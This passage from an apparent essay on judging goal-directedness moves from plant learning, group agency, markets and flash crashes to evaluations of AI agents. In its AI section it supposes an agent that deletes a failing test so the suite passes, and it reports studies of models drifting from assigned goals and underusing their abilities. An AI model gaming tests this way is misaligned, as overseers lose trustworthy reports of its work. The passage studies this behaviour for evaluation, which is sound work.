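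All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew toward where the light had last been. Of the 26 seedlings with a fan, 17 grew toward where the fan predicted light (62 percent of one group and 69 percent of the other). If each seedling had been equally likely to grow either way, at least 17 would have matched the prediction about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for learning is therefore mainly the difference between these seedlings and the undisturbed ones, and the fan could have produced much of that difference merely by disrupting growth toward the light.

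Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who did not know how each seedling had been treated scored the results. In both arrangements, trained seedlings with a fan did not differ significantly from those without (61 and 60 seedlings in one, 42 and 40 in the other). The undisturbed seedlings also behaved differently from those in the original experiment, with only a slight tendency to grow toward where the light had last been. About 40 percent of the plants grew too fast or too slowly to be included, and Markel had to use a different variety of pea.

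In their *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel could not have detected learning, because there is no reason to expect a sign of light to attract a seedling that light itself does not reliably attract. They suspected that light had leaked between the closely spaced pipes. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, answered that the original result was the surprising one. In another plant, *Arabidopsis*, bending toward light has barely begun after an hour. Yet many hours after a single hour of light, every undisturbed pea in the original study had apparently grown toward the side it came from, despite earlier light from the other side.

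As Markel says, the replication does not show that peas cannot learn, but it failed to reproduce the uniform response on which the original argument depends. Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, reports that Ponkshe and colleagues have since described their own replication attempts and proposed improvements to the method. Until someone reproduces the effect, an observer should not count associative learning among the things peas do.

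### Four claims in the dispute over plant cognition

The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides switch between claims that plants pursue goals, learn, represent things and feel. Pecere quotes the philosopher Paco Calvo, who coauthored the bean study, as saying that research should show how plants "perceive and act in an integrated and purposeful manner." Someone could accept that statement and also agree with Lincoln Taiz and colleagues, who object to talk of plants learning and feeling and consider it extremely unlikely that plants are conscious.

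Charles and Francis Darwin wrote that the root tip acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals." Taiz and colleagues reply that regulation happens all over a plant, so if anything resembled a brain, it would be the whole plant, which would make the comparison useless. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that plants lack goals, since Flint's tree regrows its trunk even though no single part controls the process.

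Calvo and Anthony Trewavas accuse their critics of circular reasoning. They are right if the critics define learning as requiring neurons, because that definition settles the question before any experiment. But *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt and colleagues, 2020) also makes an argument that does not depend on how learning is defined. It cites a review of experiments on associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

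Representation would require an inner state that stands for the pole and can guide the plant when the pole is absent. The tendrils respond to the pole's thickness before they touch it, but this may not show representation, because the roots may already be touching the pole and sending a continuous signal. An experimenter could remove the pole halfway through the plant's approach and see whether the tendrils still opened by the amount that suited its thickness.

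None of this is evidence about whether plants feel anything. Pecere mentions findings that anesthetics affect plants, but an anesthetic that stops a plant's movement by acting on its cells would do so whether or not the plant felt anything.

Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, denies that plants have intelligence in the sense of conscious or deliberate problem-solving but allows a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition. To qualify, an organism must combine several signals, select flexibly among responses, use information from beyond the present moment, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response description cannot adequately capture. Whether a plant meets the last condition depends on how long it is observed, since such a description fits Mimosa's folding over one drop but not over a day of repeated drops.

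### Natural selection

A population of peas might adapt even if a single pea does not. If leaning toward poles did harm for long enough, and some peas inherited a tendency to lean away, those peas would leave more offspring. If each generation closed a tenth of the remaining gap between the average plant and the most successful form, half the gap would close in about seven generations. That is seven years for an annual plant and about 200 for a tree with a 30-year generation, so a botanist who watched for one summer would record no correction.

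Selection can therefore pass a disturbance test for a particular trait, but that does not make it an agent. Okasha treats an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits serve a single overall goal instead of working against one another. A pea comes close, since its circling, its grip and the angle of its leaves all help it get light and produce seed. Selection as a whole does not, because it favors poisons in plants and resistance to those poisons in the insects that eat them.

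The condition can be hard to apply to plants too. Pecere quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says a plant is "partly a community and partly an individual." Two branches may share water and still shade each other, so an observer might find a goal in each branch but a less consistent one in the whole tree. Watching for longer would help reveal such conflicts but would not remove them. A thousand generations of records might show selection correcting hundreds of traits, but no single goal would predict both the poison and the resistance.

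## Judging a distributed process: organizations and markets

Unlike the branches of a tree, the people in a company are physically separate, and they may work in different cities for only part of each day. An observer can describe the company as one thing or as many people. This choice affects both first impressions of goal-directedness and the results of tests for it.

### Minds of groups and minds in groups

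In *The Paradox of Group Mind*, Cooley, Payne and colleagues asked 177 people to rate groups and individuals of 19 kinds, including accountants, Canadians and employees of Google, on scales from 0 to 100. For capacities such as planning and self-control, groups averaged 55 and named individuals 65. For capacities such as pain and fear, groups averaged 59 and named individuals 77.

The gap depends on wording. In a second study, 249 people read about a small firm in New York or about one person who worked there. Some read about "an accounting company comprised of 15 people" and others about "15 people who compose the accounting company". Readers of the second version saw about as much mind in the group as in an individual. The firm was the same in both versions, just as Morewedge's blob moved identically in all its films. The wording must therefore have changed the level of detail at which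 readers thought about the firm.

Cooley and colleagues connect this result to a trade-off that Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in 2012. The more cohesive a group seemed, the more agency people attributed to it and the less they attributed to each member.

*Lost in the crowd* (Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues, 2013) studied how belonging to a group affects judgments of its members. In one experiment, 84 commuters at a Boston station saw a picture of a sea creature, either alone or with up to four identical ones. The more companions it had, the less the commuters credited it with beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. Another 157 commuters always saw five creatures. They rated the one marked with an arrow 1.47 out of 4 when the others were of its species and 1.91 when they were not, so the number of creatures in view cannot explain the difference.

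The effect also appeared with people. Sixty-six students rated three university employees on traits that Morewedge and colleagues associate with thought and will. The employees averaged 41 out of 100 in identical uniforms and 48 in their own clothes. Seeing the uniforms seems to matter more than knowing about them, since the average was 47 when students saw the employees in their own clothes but read that they normally wore uniforms. However, the difference between 47 and 41 narrowly missed statistical significance.

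Because these were still pictures, timescale bias cannot explain the results. An observer of an organization should therefore check separately whether the level of detail affects judgments, for example by giving one set of judges a description of the firm and another a description of its staff.

People readily use the language of goals for corporations. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about an invented Acme Corporation sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). According to Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, sentences about believing, intending, wanting, knowing and deciding averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while those about feelings and vivid experiences averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Sytsma and Machery repeated the study with 51 students and gave another 22 a list of actions:

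| "Acme Corporation ..." | Average rating |
|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.1 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think corporations cannot have conscious experiences because of what corporations are made of. Sytsma and Machery reply that people may reject sentences attributing "great joy" to a corporation only because it cannot smile or laugh. Both explanations are compatible with people attributing goals to corporations, since corporations visibly do things such as release products. But the ratings measure how natural a sentence sounds, and someone might rate "Acme wants to change its image" highly while thinking that only Acme's managers want anything.

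### When majorities contradict themselves

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own. In their account, an agent represents how things are, has motives for how they should be, and can act on both. A group can do this only if its views are consistent, and their main argument is about how hard that is to achieve.

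Suppose three partners agree that their firm should build a factory if demand will rise and the firm can afford the loan, and not otherwise. They vote on each question:

| Partner | Will demand rise? | Can the firm afford the loan? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every partner is consistent, but a firm that adopts the majority's answer to each question is not. This is the *discursive dilemma*.

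An observer may need a long window to notice the dilemma. If the partners vote on demand in January, the loan in February and the factory in March, someone who attends only one meeting will see an ordinary vote. The partners' answers to the first two questions can combine in 64 ways, 6 of which produce the dilemma. If all 64 were equally likely, it would arise in about 9 percent of such decisions, and a firm that made one a month would have a 69 percent chance of facing it at least once in a year. Real partners influence one another, so the true figures could be quite different.

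By March, the firm may have told its bank that demand will rise and that it can repay a loan. To stay consistent, it must either build the factory against two partners' wishes or withdraw an earlier judgment that two partners still accept. If it followed the majority on every question, its commitments would conflict.

Other voting rules do not solve the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure for deciding connected questions like these can do all four of these things: handle every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, and settle each question by the same rule, using only what the members think about that question.

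Many groups give up the last condition. The partners could vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows. If they add a third premise, that the firm can get planning permission, and each partner rejects a different premise, then each premise passes by two votes to one. The firm builds a factory that all three partners would have voted against. An observer who tried to predict the firm's decision by asking each partner whether to build would get it wrong.

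An individualist can reply that the example involves only the partners. They chose the procedure, they follow it because they value consistency, and one of them signs the contract. Someone who knew their views on the premises and on the procedure could predict the decision about the factory without attributing any belief to the firm.

List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and organization determine the group's attitudes, but they argue that the group's view on a particular question can differ from the members' views on it. They also argue that describing the firm as an agent captures what many different sets of partners would have done. Dennett made a similar point about the stockbroker, who could have placed the order with many different finger movements.

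The individualist is right that no extra ingredient is needed, but individuals may not always be the best level of description. An observer could compare the levels by watching what happens as people leave. If a firm keeps steering toward the same results after every partner has been replaced, an observer who describes the firm does not have to start again with each new set of people. The observer can predict more from the partners' own goals if the firm changes direction whenever a new partner arrives. Either way, the observer has to watch for longer than partners usually stay, which may be decades.

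None of this requires the firm to feel anything. List (2018) says in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that the existence of group agents is relatively widely accepted, but he tentatively argues that they lack consciousness. The Acme ratings show much the same split between agency and consciousness.

### Traders who bid at random

A market can produce a result that looks like the work of a careful planner even if it has no meetings, no common plan and no views to keep consistent. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, showed this by replacing human traders with programs that named random prices.

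*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design, in which each market had 12 traders. Buyers had private values for the units they could buy, and sellers had private costs for those they could sell. The programs drew prices at random from 1 to 200 and did not learn. One version could trade at a loss. The other could not bid above its value or ask for less than its cost, and it achieved close to 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as business students did and more than the version that could trade at a loss.

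An invented market with four traders shows how the rule against losses can have this effect. Two buyers value a good at 150 and 80, and two sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 50 and 120. They keep meeting in random pairs, and each person names a random price between 0 and 200 at which they would not lose money. They trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if they trade | Chance of a trade at each meeting |
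|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 22% |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 4% |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 4% |
| 80 | 120 | −40 | 0% |

The largest possible total gain is 100, which occurs when the pair in the top row trade and the other two people don't. The top pair trade first about 75 percent of the time, because their acceptable prices overlap the most. Otherwise, two poorer trades take place and the total is 60. The average is about 90, or 90 percent efficiency. Without the rule against losses, everyone eventually trades and the total is always 60. The rule therefore raises efficiency by about 30 percentage points, even though nobody looks for a good partner.

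The result takes time to appear. The first trade takes about 13 meetings on average, so an observer who watches one meeting will probably see two people name incompatible prices and leave without trading. Repetition also matters in the original model, which assumes that traders draw new prices after each trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. In the invented market, the best-matched buyer and seller would trade 22 percent of the time if they had only one chance to agree.

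Whether these traders have goals depends partly on whether the observer treats the rule against losses as part of the market or part of the traders. Gode and Sunder call it a budget constraint and attribute the efficiency largely to the structure of the auction. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no real market could impose such a rule, because its organizers would have to know the private value each buyer places on a good and stop the buyer from bringing more money than that. They conclude that the rule must describe the traders, who accept only deals that leave them no worse off.

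The MEG score depends on which prices the observer counts as options. The buyer with a value of 80 chooses prices between 0 and 80. If the observer counts every price up to 200 as an option, the goal "avoid a loss" scores ln(200 ÷ 80), or 0.92 nats, per bid. If the market forbids prices above 80, they are not options and the score is 0. Gjerstad and Shachat have the better argument about ordinary markets, so the experiment doesn't show that traders can do without a goal, only that a very modest one is enough.

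They also deny that prices settle in the random market. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that used a simple form of learning. Random and human traders would look similar to an observer who recorded only the total gains, but very different to one who recorded every price. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, likewise writes that only some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence.

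### Consistent shoppers with an inconsistent total

Random traders can produce orderly results at the level of the market. The reverse can happen too. Suppose two shoppers each have $12 a week to spend on apples and bread. One buys up to six apples before spending anything on bread, and the other buys up to six loaves before spending anything on apples:

| Prices | Apple lover buys | Bread lover buys | Together they buy |
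|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | 6 apples | 3 apples, 6 loaves | 9 apples, 6 loaves |
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | 6 apples, 3 loaves | 6 loaves | 6 apples, 9 loaves |

Each shopper follows a fixed, sensible preference, but together they buy more of whichever food is more expensive. In the first week they spend $24 on 9 apples and 6 loaves, when 6 apples and 9 loaves would have cost $21. In the second week they spend $24 on 6 apples and 9 loaves, when the first week's basket would have cost $21. A single shopper who always preferred more food to less could not have made both choices, because the first implies preferring the first week's basket and the second implies preferring the other.

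An observer who saw only one week's total could easily attribute it to one rational shopper. The inconsistency appears only after prices change, so the observer has to watch long enough to see that happen.

In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result about *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount available. If everyone is rational, total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, depends only on relative prices, and its value sums to zero across all goods. Apart from technical conditions about prices near zero, any pattern with these three properties could come from some group of rational people, including patterns in which demand for a good rises with its price or prices never settle.

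Alan Kirman used this result in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) to criticize economic models that treat a population as one rational agent. He pointed out that even when such an agent fits the totals, it may react to a new policy differently from the population it represents. It may even prefer one of two situations when everyone in the population prefers the other.

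These results show that an observer cannot infer a market's goal from the goals of its members. The random traders show that an observer also cannot infer the members' strategies from the market's efficiency, so the observer has to test each level separately. The results do not show that real markets are usually erratic, since two shoppers who both wanted apples first would have consistent totals.

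### Price movements faster than people

A market can also stop looking purposeful when someone examines a very short record. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, including a crash and a spike that each lasted 25 milliseconds.

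Events longer than a second followed a common statistical pattern in which larger movements become rarer at a steady rate. The pattern broke down when the researchers included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and conclude that below these limits only machines set the price. They later published the work as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

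The similarity between the two figures is suggestive, but the data did not identify the traders. People could not have reacted within 25 milliseconds, but a person could have placed the order that started the movement.

Johnson and colleagues also model how programs might move together without sharing a goal. Suppose 100 programs react only to the last three price movements. The model then allows only 16 different strategies, so on average more than six programs share each one. Many may sell at the same moment because they follow the same rule, and to an observer they could look like one determined seller.

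Later studies suggest that many of the events have a simpler cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of cases. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand, which indicates that few traders were offering to trade near the current price. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr conclude that brief shortages of such offers probably explain many events, whether people or machines placed the orders, though they do not rule out other causes.

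A millisecond record could easily mislead an observer using MEG. If prices were equally likely to rise or fall at each step, ten falls in a row would get the maximum score, 6.9 nats, for the goal "lower the price". But Johnson and colleagues selected events with at least ten moves in one direction. Any long random record will contain such runs, so the observer has to calculate the score over the whole record or allow for the selection. One big order can also cause a run too large to be chance, without anyone aiming at the final price.

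An observer can treat an event as a disturbance and check whether the price returns to its earlier level. Braun and colleagues followed each event for 100 trades. The price had almost recovered after a single trade in a quarter of cases, but it recovered completely within 100 trades in fewer than 40 percent. Over that span, the market does not reliably steer the price back. It might still do so over hours, but an observer would need to know whether the old price was still appropriate, since news might have changed the company's value.

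An observer who records prices once a minute has only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of catching a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds and reverses at once. The day's record may show goods passing from people who value them less to people who value them more, and omit the crash. That record and one that captures the crash can both be accurate. Anyone who calls the market purposeful from the day's record is judging the results of many trades, which no observer could see in 25 milliseconds.

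### Beer's maxim and the length of the record

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, proposed judging organizations by the rule of thumb that "the purpose of a system is what it does." In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he argued that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. The rule is a useful check on mission statements. If a company says that safety comes first but accepts a high accident rate year after year, an observer has reason to doubt the statement.

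The difficulty is that every system does many things, and which ones stand out depends on how long the observer watches. An invented supermarket might give these results:

| Observation window | What the supermarket does | Its purpose according to the maxim |
|---|---|---|
| One morning | Its delivery vans block a street | To block the street |
| Three months | It sells milk for less than it paid | To lose money on milk |
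| Three years | It gains customers and a rival closes | To dominate the local trade |
| Thirty years | It goes bankrupt | To go bankrupt |

The purpose an observer attributes to the supermarket also depends on where they draw the system's boundary. They might say that it exists to draw shoppers away from the high street if they include the whole town, or to pay invoices if they include only its accounts department.

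Beer knew that the maxim could give absurd results. He lived in Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from traveling by train. He also described a carmaker that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways before the parts arrived. The company might have seen this as a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He used such examples to support the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer".

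An observer can test which of its effects a system steers toward by disturbing them and seeing which ones it restores. For example, a supermarket's delivery vans may cause a traffic jam. If the council closes the street to vans, the supermarket will find another route to keep its shelves full, but nobody there will try to restore the jam. If the new route creates another jam, the observer can separate the two effects by having the vans come at night. The staff should be just as satisfied with full shelves and an empty street. By this test, the supermarket maintains its deliveries, and the jam is a side effect.

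Cheap milk requires a different test because the supermarket sets the low price deliberately. Kenton and colleagues would change what the low price achieves. If customers stopped coming in for the milk and the supermarket then raised the price, selling at a loss was a means of attracting them. The observer has to wait until the managers have seen the new sales figures and had a chance to respond. If the test ended after a week, the loss could look like a goal in itself.

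The supermarket would resist bankruptcy, for instance by borrowing money or closing its worst branches. It may have spent years trying to avoid the result that would be its purpose according to the maxim.

The maxim also excludes goals that a system pursues but fails to reach. A charity may try for decades to eliminate a disease without succeeding. If it moves its money to a new treatment when the old one stops working, and sends its staff by another road when a flood blocks the usual one, it is working toward fewer cases even if the number keeps rising.

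## Judging a single AI agent over short and long runs

A charity has only one history, but an observer can restart an AI agent from the same point as often as they like. An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools, so that the text it writes can run a command or place an order, and the results come back to it as more text. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a program. An observer could watch it at any of these levels:

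| Unit | What the observer records | What could count as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Each word or word fragment | Producing that token |
| Action | One command, such as opening a file | The command's immediate result, such as seeing the file |
| Run | Everything from the request until the agent stops | A program that passes its tests |
| Many runs | The same request, repeated exactly or with changes | A result that the runs keep reaching when the obstacles change |
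| Training history | Successive versions of the model and what training rewarded | Whatever the training selected for, such as high test scores |

If the agent repairs the fault, a single run is consistent with both the goal of producing a working program and the goal of making the tests pass. The observer can distinguish these goals with further runs in which deleting the failing test would be easier than repairing the fault. A goal that is evident only in the training history may belong to the training process and not to the finished model, just as a thermostat's designers may have goals that the thermostat lacks.

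At the level of tokens, almost any text looks goal-directed. Suppose a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and always picks the one it rates most probable. The goal "produce exactly this text" predicts every choice, so each token gets the maximum MEG score of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, and a 200-token reply gets about 2,300 nats, whether it is a proof or gibberish. The same problem arises if the model samples tokens in proportion to its probabilities, because an observer can set the utility of each token to the logarithm of its probability. With *β* equal to 1, this goal reproduces the model's behavior exactly, and the score measures only how predictable the text is. To learn more, the observer has to score something the text brings about, such as whether a program in the reply works.

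### Using an ability and having it

An agent that fails to bring about a result may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks:

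| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random moves and distracting text | The abilities above, and building a given arrangement |
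| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. With five blocks, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 centimeters, and a tower of the best two averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures accurately enough to average 17.2 but averages only 16.1. Its score is its gain over random picking divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.1 ÷ 2.2, or 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and is capable of only 16.1 scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are no taller.

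Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so a model needed to measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

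The models ranked much the same across the four tasks, and broadly the same when the researchers made a tower collapse and watched whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests that the researchers measured a fairly stable trait. But all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now less useful than the method.

The score depends on comparing short tasks with longer ones. If a model is also careless on the short tasks, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also scored only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded brief answers might skip measurements because it is pursuing brevity, so it could score low on the prompt's goal but high on that one.

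Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so doing nothing is the best it can do, and a careless definition might count it as fully goal-directed. Under the formula, its actual, random and best results are all the same, so its score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. This is a sensible result because a stone has no ability that it could use or fail to use.

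### Reading a map inside the model

Researchers can also separate inability from indifference by examining how the model represents its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 grids. It chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest, and 100 percent of the time on open grids but only 67 percent in mazes. They wanted to know whether its wrong moves made sense given its internal representation of the grid.

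To recover the model's picture of the grid, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Using activity from before the model began reasoning about its move, the probe got about 75 percent of squares right. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map.

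Some of those matches must be coincidence, because several moves can be equally good on a map. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did (82.5 percent against 87 percent). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

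Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activity. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5 percent using activity from afterward. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the activity from before reasoning, getting five in a row right 7.3 percent of the time and seven in a row 3.8 percent. Random guessing would get five right only 0.1 percent of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a path to a goal rarely doubles back. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent afterward. The model's activity therefore seems to encode a rough long-range plan before reasoning and a more precise next move afterward.

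Evidence from inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior. An agent may turn left because it is mistaken about where the goal is or because it is going for a useless key. Internal evidence might also reveal a goal before the agent has had a chance to act on it. But a probe can find only the categories its designers gave it. This probe's categories were agents, goals, walls and empty squares, so it could not have shown that the model was tracking something else.

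A model can also contain information that doesn't guide its actions. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Changing one layer of the network at the points in the text where they had read the map did not alter the model's choices. Changing all layers at once did, but only at certain points in the text. These experiments were preliminary. Until someone can show that changing the map makes the model move toward the new position, the map is better evidence of what information the model contains than of what goal it is pursuing.

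### Goal drift

All these tests end within minutes or hours, and an agent might pursue a goal well for that long but abandon it later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news reports and emails that favored the opposite goal, such as profit, but it was never ordered to switch.

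The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Telling the model that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

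In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already held than to buy more, so an observer who recorded only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

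The content of the record may matter more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated for the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the model's replies with nonsense, the scores rose as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that models copy their own earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

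Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the fund experiments. Most models did recover in a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort patients into a queue. An agent that keeps to its goal after a clean start may therefore still fail to do so after taking over from an agent that has drifted.

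Menon and colleagues also changed the score so that it describes the current state of the fund instead of its whole history. Suppose one agent invests correctly for 20 quarters and wrongly for the last 10, while another invests wrongly for the first 10 and correctly for the last 20. Over all 30 quarters, both have put a third of their money in the wrong place and score 0.33. For the latest quarter alone, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

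Whether an agent's goal has changed depends on how the observer describes that goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at changing an agent's behavior when they appealed to its training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An agent that switches from cutting emissions to pursuing profit after an email from worried pensioners has dropped the goal "cut emissions", but it may have been pursuing "help whoever is asking" all along. An observer could test this by having the pensioners ask it to return to cutting emissions. An agent with the broader goal should switch back, while one that copies its recent behavior should keep pursuing profit.

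Some apparent drift may also come from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once they stated explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Drift is a change within a run. An observer can also ask whether an agent goes wrong in the same way each time it repeats a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into two parts:

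error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results scatter around their average. An agent's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent repeatedly writes a program that has to pass ten tests, and on average the program fails half of them. If it fails the same five every time, the agent's error-incoherence is 0. If it has a 50 percent chance of failing each test, the error is still 0.5, but bias² and variance are 0.25 each, so the error-incoherence is 50 percent.

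Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent.

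Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their results support this for short tasks with known answers, but their measure compares the outcomes of separate runs. An agent that faithfully pursued a different wrong goal in each run would therefore have high variance, while one that strayed from its goal at the same step every time, and so reached the same wrong answer, would have high bias.

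Consistent failure may also have nothing to do with goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed the mixed tasks half the time, only about 17 percent of its error was inconsistent. The consistent error could easily come from lack of ability, since a model that cannot do a task fails at it every time.

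### What a time horizon measures

Those figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should have a 50 percent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A 27-hour horizon would refer to how long the task takes people, so it would not mean that the model steadily pursues a goal for 27 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours.

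Running for longer also doesn't lengthen an agent's time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that answered routine emails correctly for a year would be very persistent but might have a time horizon of only ten minutes. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C for decades, though it can't do any of METR's tasks.

Horizons also vary with skills that have little to do with goals. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. An agent can misread a button without losing its goal. The time a task takes humans is also an inconsistent measure of its difficulty for AIs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between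 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

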